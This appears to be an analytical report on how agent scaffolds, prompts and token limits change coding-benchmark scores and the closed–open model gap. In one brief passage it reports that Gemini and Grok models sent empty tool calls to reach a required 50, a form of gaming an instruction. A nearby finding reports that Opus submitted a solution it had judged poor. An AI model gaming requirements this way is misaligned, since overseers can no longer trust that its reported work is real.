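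Kimi's 11% score in PI is a poor measure of what the model can do. In 25 of its 62 Terminal-Bench runs in PI, the provider's connection broke off in the middle of a response, and Li and colleagues counted these runs as failures. They attribute such losses to the scaffold's poor recovery from errors, but an unreliable connection is also a hosting problem.

These mechanisms explain much of Kimi's pattern. It is less clear that they explain the results for Claude Opus 5, which solved 36 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in PI, even though the PI runs cost more ($20.28 per task, compared with $12.93 in OpenHands).

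### The rerun as a yardstick

Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so their table cannot show how much the scores would have moved if nothing had changed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares each change of scaffold with a rerun, in which the same model attempts the same tasks again with the same scaffold and settings.

Liu and Han tested seven models in three widely used scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, was closed, and the other six came from Chinese developers. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark. Liu and Han divided them into a hard set of the 45 hardest, which annotators had judged would take a programmer more than an hour, and a larger set of 447 others. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four also attempted the larger one. The agents had no web access.

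For each pair of runs, Liu and Han counted the tasks that passed in one and failed in the other. On the hard set, a rerun changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. On the larger set, where they ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in every scaffold, a rerun changed 6–8% of outcomes and switching scaffolds changed 7–8%.

The agents' behaviour fits this. Liu and Han measured the overlap between the files edited in two attempts at the same task, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.80 for two reruns, 0.79 for attempts in different scaffolds, and 0.74 for attempts by different models. They also looked for tasks that one scaffold could solve reliably and another could not. In 12 cases, only one of a pair of scaffolds solved the task in each of the two runs. The same scaffold solved it both times in 5 of these cases, and a different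 one solved it each time in the other 7, which is about what chance would produce.

Average scores differed little between scaffolds. On the larger set, Liu and Han compared three pairs of scaffolds on each of four models. In eight of the twelve comparisons, they could conclude with 90% confidence that the scores differed by no more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

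Their results also show that a single run can easily mislead. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference even after correcting for multiple comparisons. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Someone who had done only the second run would have reported a scaffold effect. On the hard set, another model, HY4-Preview, solved 23, 26 and 21 tasks in the three scaffolds on the first attempt and 24 in each on the second.

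### What the exceptions do to the closed–open gap

Two large effects remained, and both involved open-weight models. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. It solved 27 tasks in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Claude Opus 5.5's score varied by only 2 points across scaffolds on the larger set and 4 on the hard one, so most of the open-weight models' gains and losses changed the gap. The table shows Claude Opus 5.5's lead, in points, with each scaffold.

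| Compared with | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, larger set | 16.9 | 13.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hardest tasks | 28.5 | 36.7 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | 11.7 | 11.3 | 9.8 |

Moving from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode widens Claude's lead over Qwen3.8-27B by 9.5 points but narrows its lead over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks by 12 points, so OpenCode is not biased for or against open-weight models as a group. If a tester reports only the gap between Claude and the best open-weight model on the larger set, which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in every scaffold, the choice of scaffold changes that gap by only 2 points. Claude's scores on the larger set cover only the 391 tasks it completed in all three scaffolds, but this makes less than a point of difference where a check is possible.

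The Qwen result probably comes from an output cap, as some of the losses in PI did. OpenCode limits a response to 32,000 tokens and does not ask the model to continue if the response is cut off. On the larger set, 34 runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 runs, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one of those runs failed because of the cap. Liu and Han then quadrupled OpenCode's cap on the 73 affected tasks. It passed 99 of 146 attempts instead of 86, which fits this explanation but could still be chance (p = 0.076).

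They also reran OpenCode, with and without Claude Code's prompt, on 41 tasks it had failed because its response was cut off or it left the code unchanged. It passed 63% of the attempts with the prompt and 59% without it. OpenCode had failed all 41 tasks the first time under its own prompt, so many of those failures were bad luck, and which tasks the cap cuts short varies from run to run.

The study includes only one closed model, too few to tell whether closed models are generally less sensitive to the scaffold. Li and colleagues' results suggest they are not, since Claude Opus 5, a closed model, has the largest swing in their Terminal-Bench table.

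### Are stronger models less sensitive?

If stronger models needed less help from their scaffolds, a poor shared scaffold would hurt the weaker model more and exaggerate the gap. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) notes that published predictions conflict on this. In one, the strongest model gains most from a good scaffold, and in another, the gains shrink as models improve. The study itself tested very small models. Nine runs of the smallest model in one scaffold produced nothing because the model repeated a single failing command until it ran out of room.

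Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, put the question to a direct test and registered the predictions in advance. GAIA sets an assistant practical questions that involve searching the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five closed models three attempts at each of 139 questions, with reasoning mode off, in three scaffolds:

- **ReAct** alternates between thinking and acting in a single loop.
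- **Planner-actor-rater** gives the same model three roles. It plans, carries out the plan, and then judges the answer and sends it back if necessary.
- **Planner-executor** has the model write a plan without tools, then follow it in a fresh conversation.

These are the percentages of correct answers on the harder of the two levels tested, leaving out attempts that a software fault had interrupted.

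| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the test, had the largest difference, 28 points. Starace had predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold, and concluded that this was wrong. The scaffold effects differed significantly between models (p < 0.0001). The prediction did hold among the Claude models on the easier level, where the difference was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

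However, the ReAct scaffold also had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it lacked a text editor. Some of the 28 points may therefore come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organises the work. Starace acknowledges this and calls the comparison between the other two scaffolds the clean one. In that comparison, the difference on the harder level is 1 point for Opus, 3 for Sonnet and 26 for Haiku, which is the order Starace originally predicted. Gemini, a leading model, differs by 11 points, so the pattern doesn't extend neatly beyond the Claude family. The evidence against the prediction depends heavily on the ReAct scaffold, which had different tools.

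The results also depend on how the software fault is handled. It interrupted attempts by Claude models, mostly in the two planning scaffolds, and Starace reports results with and without those attempts. Counting them as wrong answers shrinks Opus's 28-point difference to 14. GPT-5.5 leads Opus by 21 points in ReAct, but in planner-actor-rater it trails Opus by 6 points if the interrupted attempts are left out and leads by 8 if they count as failures. Neither treatment is clearly right. Counting the interrupted attempts penalizes Claude for a software error, while dropping them may remove harder questions, because the fault tended to appear after the software had trimmed a long history.

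### Rankings that change with the scaffold

Leaderboards that test many models in more than one scaffold also show changes in rank. In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which usually runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one made for the benchmark. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On GAIA it was 0.17, which means only about 58% of model pairs kept the same order. DeepSeek V3 was among the models that moved furthest. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the rankings stayed largely the same.

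They also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do. The analysis first adjusts for what each run cost, so this result doesn't describe raw scores. A model's price probably reflects some of its capability, so the adjustment may remove part of the difference between models. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes their effects hard to separate from the benchmark's own. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark Liu and Han discuss, models made more difference than scaffolds. Scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model held fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold held fixed. Twelve models would tend to span a wider range than five scaffolds even if both varied equally, but the ratio would then be about 1.4 rather than 3.4.

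When models score close together, changes in rank also look more dramatic than they are. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking rules in five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each pairing of model and scaffold. One Qwen model ranked first, with 93.6%, when a second step reviewed its work, and last, with 82.1%, when it had to search for the rules. The scaffold made a significant difference for two of the four models and no difference for a third. But the test of whether the effects differed between models fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), and the margins of error of neighbouring models overlapped.

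In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in three scaffolds and by three tasks in a fourth. The fourth scaffold tripled the lead, but the difference was only two tasks.

A related claim is that different scaffolds let a model solve different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each reach 100% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, if someone picked the best scaffold for each task after seeing the results. Picking the best of several runs with the same scaffold would also raise the score. If a model has a 50% chance on a task, at least one of three identical attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time. Without such reruns, no one can tell how much of the 100% comes from the scaffolds and how much from extra attempts.

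### Why the studies disagree

#### Chance

If a model solves 40% of 63 pass-or-fail tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 63), or 6.2 points. This includes the luck of which tasks end up in the benchmark, but every scaffold in Li and colleagues' study faced the same 63. If 13% of outcomes change in a rerun, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the difference between two runs' scores has a standard deviation of √(0.13 / 63), or 4.5 points, which corresponds to about 3 points for each score.

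The gap between two models on the same tasks would then vary by about 4.5 points from one run to the next. Chance alone would typically put about 9 points between the smallest and largest of four such gaps, compared with the 19 points in the Terminal-Bench table. With the full 6-point error, that spread would be about 18 points, and chance could explain almost all of the observed difference. Which estimate is closer depends on how many Terminal-Bench outcomes change in a rerun, which Li and colleagues did not measure. Claude's fall from 57% to 30% is too large to be chance under either assumption, since it is three standard deviations even under the less favourable one. The difference between a 10-point gap and a 13-point gap could easily be chance.

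*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) was also too small to settle whether a scaffold effect of a few points exists. It tested two models in three scaffolds, with one run of 50 tasks for each pairing. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was borderline significant. The gap between the two models was 10 points in one scaffold and 4 in each of the others. In four of the six pairings, the published pass rates also disagree with the paper's counts of solved tasks by one or two tasks, an error of 2 to 4 points on top of any chance variation.

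#### Running into limits

Some effects repeat, so chance doesn't explain everything. In both of the large studies, the best-understood losses occur when a run hits a limit, such as a deadline, an output cap or a rule about repeated actions. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows how much such limits can matter by comparing two settings of one scaffold. The first kept the full history of the work and stopped when that history outgrew the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The second shortened older tool results and intervened when the model kept repeating itself.

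With a context window of 20,480 tokens, switching to the second setting raised the number of tasks that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved from 43 to 72 out of 169, a gain of 17 percentage points. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the model solved about the same number under both settings.

A token budget can turn a difference in token use into a difference in score. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another scaffold, Goose, while their pass rates differed by at most 8 points. Liu and Han took their finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where all three scaffolds had scored about 83%, and counted every run with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. The scores fell to 54% for Claude Code, 49% for OpenCode and 34% for mini-SWE-agent. The model might have worked differently if it had been told about the limit. Still, a tight budget could make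 three equally good scaffolds score very differently, and it would lower some models' scores more than others'.

Hard tasks tend to be long, which gives a run more chances to hit a limit. If each step had a 1% chance of a fault that ends the run, such faults would end 39% of 50-step runs and 87% of 200-step runs. A model that made the fault half as often would lose 22% of the 50-step runs and 63% of the 200-step runs. The gap between the models would grow from 17 points to 24, even though neither had become better or worse at the work itself.

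Easy tasks leave little room for a scaffold effect. On Liu and Han's larger set, Claude Opus 5.5 had the same result in all three scaffolds on 373 of 391 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the rest. No model solved more than about 60% of Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench tasks, so those are closer to the hard set. Studies of long, difficult tasks will therefore tend to find larger scaffold effects, and more noise, than studies made up mostly of solvable, medium-length tasks.

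#### Faulty connections

Connecting a scaffold to a benchmark takes some code, and mistakes in that code can look like properties of the scaffold. Liu and Han cite an earlier comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point difference is larger than any scaffold effect in the studies above.

The researchers had a smaller version of this problem in their own tests. OpenCode downloads its search program the first time it needs it, which fails when the agent has no internet access, so they installed the program in advance. Without this fix, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the 45 hard tasks and about 2 points lower on the larger set. Qwen3.8-27B scored 2 points higher without it on the larger set, a difference within the range of chance.

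Li and colleagues had to make similar decisions. OpenHands would have capped responses at 16,000 tokens on their connection, so they raised the limit to 128,000. openJiuwen had no ready-made agent for these benchmarks, so they assembled one from its parts. Their version of DeepSeek Harness was a pre-release. Liu and Han instead used three established products and checked most of the settings that differed between them. Some of the disagreement between the two studies may therefore arise because Li and colleagues used less polished software.

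A fault like PI's missing timeout counts toward the typical-use gap, since customers who use PI unmodified will lose those runs too. In a measure of maximum capability, the same fault is elicitation shortfall, because a skilled team would add a timeout in minutes or choose another scaffold. If each side uses its best of the four scaffolds, the gap is 17 points on Terminal-Bench 4, 2 on TUA-Bench and 4 on ALE-CLI. Picking the best of four single runs also favors lucky runs, so each side would need fresh runs in its chosen scaffold before anyone relied on these figures.

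## Do models score best in their own developers' scaffolds?

Many AI companies make scaffolds as well as models. Anthropic has Claude Code, OpenAI has Codex, Moonshot AI has Kimi Code and Z.ai has ZCode. A model's native scaffold is the one made by its own developer. Testers can run each model in its native scaffold or run them all in a common one, and there are objections to both.

A common scaffold may lower the score of a model trained to work inside its developer's product, because the tools are unfamiliar. In a native scaffold, the score may reflect the developer's software engineering as well as the model's ability, and it can even include another model's work. For example, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) point out in *DCAS* that Claude Code may by default pass quick jobs, such as finding files, to a smaller Claude model.

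When each model runs in its native scaffold, the scaffold effects no longer cancel out:

> measured gap = difference in model effects + difference in scaffold effects + difference in interactions + chance

Testing each model in its own developer's scaffold should avoid pairing it with a scaffold that suits it poorly, but the measured gap between models then includes the difference in the scaffolds' effects. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much models gain from using their own developers' scaffolds.

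### How training ties a model to its tools

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. In a common version, the model attempts the same task several times in a scaffold, and each attempt gets a weight:

> advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The reward is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and a failed one about −0.6. Training then makes all the text of the successful attempts more likely, without distinguishing the reasoning that found the bug from the name of the edit command or the order of its arguments.

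The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a model trained in a single scaffold can come to depend on the way that scaffold arranges the conversation history, and do worse when the arrangement changes.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits in several model families. GPT models tend to change code with apply_patch, a command that expects a particular format. Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, but better when the same functions were split into separate tools. An instruction to make at least 50 tool calls encouraged Claude models to check their assumptions, while Gemini and Grok often sent empty calls until they reached 50.

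A change in command format alone can lower an agent's success rate. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained agents on simulated household tasks and then changed only the commands. To move to a drawer, an agent had to send `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` instead of `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. The prompt described the new commands. Agents trained in a scaffold with one-line tool descriptions and no hints had done well before the change, but their success rate fell sharply after it. Agents trained with more guidance coped better.

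### What the 29-point loss measures

Thangarajah and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lose up to 29 points in another, a figure that other studies often cite, including Liu and Han's. The figure comes from a version of Qwen3-30B that the company Nebius fine-tuned on transcripts from OpenHands. These are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved before and after that training.

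| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| After | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Gain | 24.5 | 19.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

The loss is the difference between 49.7 in OpenHands and 20.4 in mini-SWE-agent. Fine-tuning improved the model in all four scaffolds, but most in the one that supplied the transcripts. Before fine-tuning, the model already scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, so the fine-tuning accounts for about 18 of the 29 points. Both OpenHands scores come from earlier reports rather than from Thangarajah and colleagues' runs, so different test settings may explain some of the rest.

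They conclude that fine-tuning causes the dependence on one scaffold, since their untrained models' scores spanned a smaller range overall. But another untrained model, Qwen3-32B, lost 21 points between two scaffolds, solving 29% of the tasks in OpenHands and only 8% in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego, a fine-tuned version of it, lost only 15 points between the same two. It dropped much further in OpenCode, scoring 8.4%, compared with 52.6% in OpenHands. OpenCode could not read the format of SWE-Lego's commands, so most attempts contained no usable action.

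Their own training experiment is better evidence that fine-tuning can create a home advantage. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful transcripts of GLM-4.7 working in Claude Code. Qwen3-Coder's score rose from 42.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code, but only from 46.0% to 47.6% in OpenCode and from 35.4% to 39.2% in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code therefore replaced OpenCode as its best scaffold.

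Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately in four scaffolds and tested each trained version in its own training scaffold. The scores are again percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Scaffold | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8 | 26.4 | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8 | 34.6 | 4.8 |
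| PI | 34.2 | 40.4 | 6.2 |
| Qwen Code (native) | 34.6 | 35.2 | 0.6 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the model's large gain in Codex to that scaffold's unfamiliar tools. The model had least to learn in its native scaffold. A tester who had chosen Codex as the common scaffold would have recorded 3.8% for a model that could solve about 35%. But at the start the model scored only 0.4 points higher in its native scaffold than in PI, a difference of two tasks out of 500, and by the end it scored 5 points higher in PI. The model needed a scaffold it could operate, which didn't have to be its developer's.

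### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

These experiments used small models, most of them fine-tuned by outsiders. The strongest models may not depend on their native scaffolds to the same degree.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures agents by their time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR usually runs models in two general scaffolds, a simple ReAct loop and Triframe. At every step, Triframe generates several possible actions, has other copies of the model rate them, and carries out the best. Some people doubted the results because they expected Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to do much better in Claude Code and Codex, which the companies had put a lot of work into making good at software engineering.

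In February 2026 METR tested whether models score best in their own developers' scaffolds by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It re-estimated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards METR's own scaffold but isn't statistically significant. Earlier tests with other Claude and GPT models had not shown major improvements either.

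METR checked whether it had treated the two products unfairly. It read transcripts of tasks where they did much worse, and corrected cases where the scoring had rejected right answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. METR also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million in case it needed more, but this barely changed the result.

METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work along the way, whereas its tests run with no one present. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 sometimes followed its plan in Claude Code to the last step, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

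The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the products. METR compared each one with whichever of its own two scaffolds scored better for that model in preliminary measurements, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version made for Codex. It doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be sizeable.

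### An advantage that changes sign

A model that has memorised the answers depends less on a good scaffold, so public benchmarks could hide any advantage from using its developer's own scaffold. Arjmandi (2026) avoided this in *Harness or Model?* by using private programming tasks and contest problems published after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 80 tasks in both Anthropic's agent software and deepagents, a scaffold that works with any developer's models. GPT-5.5 attempted the same tasks in both OpenAI's Codex and deepagents. Each model made two attempts per task in each scaffold.

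| Model and tasks | Native | deepagents | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.3 (−4.4 to +6.9) |
| Opus 4.8, all 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.3 (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| Opus 4.8, 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) |
| Opus 4.8, 19 contest problems | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 (+2.6 to +44.7) |

Neither model had a detectable overall advantage in its native scaffold, although the intervals are too wide to rule out an advantage of several points. In its native scaffold, Opus scored lower on repository tasks, which involve changing existing software, but higher on contest problems. If the benchmark had equal numbers of each, the same results would put the native scaffold about 7 points ahead.

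Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. A permutation test gives p = 0.003 for the difference between the two kinds of task, but the tasks could have been divided in other ways. The 80 tasks were also not a random sample. They included every task on which Opus and GPT-5.5, each in its native scaffold, had different results in a first round. Such tasks made up 30% of the 80 but only 9% of the original 256.

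The result also depends on how the tester grades attempts that reach the 20-minute time limit. Opus reached it in 32 of 160 attempts in deepagents and in one attempt in Anthropic's software. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed when time ran out, and 11 of the 32 interrupted attempts passed. If every interrupted attempt had counted as a failure, Opus would have scored 43% in deepagents, almost 6 points less than in its native scaffold. The native scaffold's lead for GPT-5.5 would have grown to about 3 points. The native scaffolds were faster, so a test that requires the agent to finish on time would favor them.

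### Better than the average scaffold, or the best?

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, and compared each native scaffold with the best of the four common ones. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, while Codex was not the best for GPT-6 Astra on any.

The best of the four common scaffolds is a demanding standard, because a tester who has to choose one in advance can't count on picking the best one. The table therefore shows the native scaffold's lead in points over both the best of the four and their average.

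| Benchmark | Claude Code, over average | Claude Code, over best | Codex, over average | Codex, over best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | +7.0 | +3.5 | −0.6 | −2.7 |
| ALE-CLI | +4.8 | +1.1 | +1.8 | −2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | +8.3 | −7.9 | +1.6 | −4.8 |

Measured against the average, a common scaffold would typically lower Claude's score by 5 to 8 points and GPT's by almost nothing. A common scaffold would therefore have favoured GPT over Claude, even though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made any of the four scaffolds. However, these are single runs, and 8.3 points on Terminal-Bench 4 is only about five tasks.

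Li and colleagues ran no other model in Claude Code, so their results can't show whether Claude Code suits Claude in particular or is just a good scaffold. Liu and Han did run other developers' models in Claude Code and found that it gave them no consistent advantage. In their tests, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in the other two scaffolds on the hard tasks, and only about 2 points better on the larger set, with a plausible range of 0 to 4. Claude's advantage in Claude Code therefore seems small on bug fixing and may be larger on more varied terminal work.

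### Open-weight models in other companies' scaffolds

Testers often run open-weight models in a scaffold that a closed-model company built for its own models. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested seven models in Claude Code, which is native to only one of them, Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 36 long tasks in AI research and engineering, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. The paper then retested three of the models in their native scaffolds and in OpenCode, which isn't tied to any developer. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, averaged over three attempts.

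Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, scored 0.055 higher in Moonshot's own scaffold, Kimi Code, than in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 0.019 higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Claude Code. But moving to OpenCode, which neither developer made, raised their scores nearly as much, by 0.046 and 0.014. Most of Kimi's gain therefore came from leaving Claude Code, and the remaining 0.009 is too small to credit to Moonshot's engineering. Kimi's best score in three attempts changed less than its average, so the gain came mainly from fewer bad runs.

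The three models stayed in the same order throughout, but the gaps between them changed. Opus led GPT-5.5 by 0.076 when both ran in Claude Code and by 0.057 when each ran in its native scaffold. The same switch to native scaffolds shrank its lead over Kimi by 0.055. Testing every model in Claude Code had exaggerated Claude's lead over both the open-weight model and the closed one.

DeepSeek's models show no such benefit from running in DeepSeek's own scaffolds. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in four scaffolds. It scored lowest in DeepSeek Harness on two benchmarks, and highest there on Terminal-Bench 4, by a single task. In Liu and Han's study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own command-line scaffold and between 19 and 23 in the three others.

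A very plain scaffold may also suit a strong open-weight model. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models, including Kimi K3, on 58 chains of coding requests. No model scored clearly higher in Codex, OpenHands or PI than in the plainer mini-SWE-agent, and in five of the twelve comparisons the score was clearly lower. GLM-5.3-Flash broke existing software tests in 26% of chains in mini-SWE-agent and in 36–62% in the other three scaffolds. But mini-SWE-agent was the worst scaffold for most of the smaller models that Thangarajah and colleagues tested. A common scaffold that was fair to one generation of open-weight models may therefore not be fair to the next.

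#### Training in several scaffolds

Some developers now train a model in several scaffolds so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, according to *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The evidence that it works is mixed, though *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained this way did better in unfamiliar scaffolds than models trained in only one.

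Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on attempts from four scaffolds and found gains of only 0.5 to 0.8 points in those scaffolds, and no significant gain in a fifth. Its scores in the four training scaffolds still differed by up to 7 points. But this is a weak test of the idea because the model solved only 2% to 9% of the tasks, which gave it few successes to learn from.

#### Adapting a common scaffold

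Testers can also adjust a common scaffold slightly for each model family. Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon, built one that accommodates differences such as the edit command GPT models tend to use. Within the margin of error, it matched or beat the developers' published scores in 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. The models included open-weight ones from Alibaba, OpenAI and Moonshot. Four of the five shortfalls were on SWE-Bench Pro, whose public version exposes some future code changes, which can inflate scores. If developers' own scaffolds gave their models a large advantage that no one else could reproduce, the common scaffold should have fallen short much more often.

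Learning each family's habits took work, and a tester who does this only for Claude and GPT will widen the measured gap. Arjmandi's study shows what can happen to a model that gets less attention. DeepSeek V3.2 ran only in deepagents, where just 14 of its 80 attempts finished normally, 30 ended in agent errors and 29 ran out of time. Its score of 19.7%, against about 50% for the leading closed models, reflects the set-up as much as the model.

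#### Native scaffolds for one side only

Giving native scaffolds only to closed models also distorts the gap. On TUA-Bench, the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 2 points when each used its best common scaffold. Letting closed models also use Claude Code and Codex raised the lead to 4.5 points, because Claude scored higher in Claude Code. The lead didn't change on the other two benchmarks. Li and colleagues didn't test Kimi in Kimi Code or GLM in ZCode. Z.ai advertises that GLM scores 2.4 points higher in ZCode than in Claude Code.

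The 4.5-point lead may be the relevant figure for a buyer choosing between finished products. It is a less convincing measure of the models themselves, because people can also connect open-weight models to Claude Code. Those models would then share any part of Claude Code's advantage that comes from good software rather than from a special fit with Claude.

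## How do prompts, token budgets and tuning effort favour one side?

Two models may run in the same scaffold on the same tasks, but the tester still has to write a prompt, decide when to cut off a run, and choose how much work to put into tuning each model. Any of these decisions can change the measured gap, even when the tester treats both models identically.

### An answer format near the ceiling

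The Z.ai prompt that CAISI used for its mathematics benchmarks asks for an explanation, then the exact answer on a separate line, then a confidence from 0% to 100%. GLM-5.2 lost 5–10% without this prompt, and the loss probably has little to do with mathematical ability. Scoring software has to find the final answer in the reply, and it may miss a correct one in the middle of a paragraph.

The prompt matters a great deal here because GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on the three mathematics benchmarks. If the chance of success on a question falls from 97% to 90%, the model gets more than three times as many questions wrong. Its log-odds fall by 1.28, or about 220 points on CAISI's scale, which equals four months of progress at the average rate of 54 points a month. The same drop of 7 percentage points in the middle of the range, from 53.5% to 46.5%, would lower the score by about 50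 points, or less than a month of progress.

Leaving out the prompt would badly distort a lag based on mathematics alone, but it would hardly affect CAISI's overall estimate. The three benchmarks have 143 questions in total, so a drop of 7 percentage points means about ten fewer correct answers. CAISI estimates capability from how many questions in a given set a model solves, regardless of which ones. If the other benchmarks supplied 1,000 questions, each with a 75% chance of success, ten fewer correct answers would lower the capability estimate by about 9 points, or five days of progress.

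CAISI does not specify whether the other models also got Z.ai's prompt. If they didn't, only GLM-5.2 had a format chosen by its developer. If they did, Claude and GPT answered in a format that Z.ai had chosen for its own model. Either way, the mathematics scores are too close for the models' ranking to mean much.

### One prompt for every model

Evaluators usually try to avoid favouritism by giving every model the same prompt. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, comparing a public leaderboard's fixed prompt with four alternatives on seven benchmarks. One alternative asked the model to reason step by step, and two used software to search for better prompts for each model. The table shows average scores, with the best of the five prompts for each model in the last column.

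| Model | Fixed prompt | Step by step | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B (open-weight) | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

The best closed model leads the best open-weight model by 13.7 points with the fixed prompt and by 9.0 when each model gets its best prompt, so the fixed prompt exaggerated the gap by about half. Asking every model to reason step by step gives a gap of 8.7 points, almost the same as choosing a prompt for each one. The fixed prompt was unfair mainly because it didn't ask for reasoning. This lowered o3 Mini's score only a little, because it reasons before answering anyway, but it lowered the two open-weight models' scores by 7 and 11 points.

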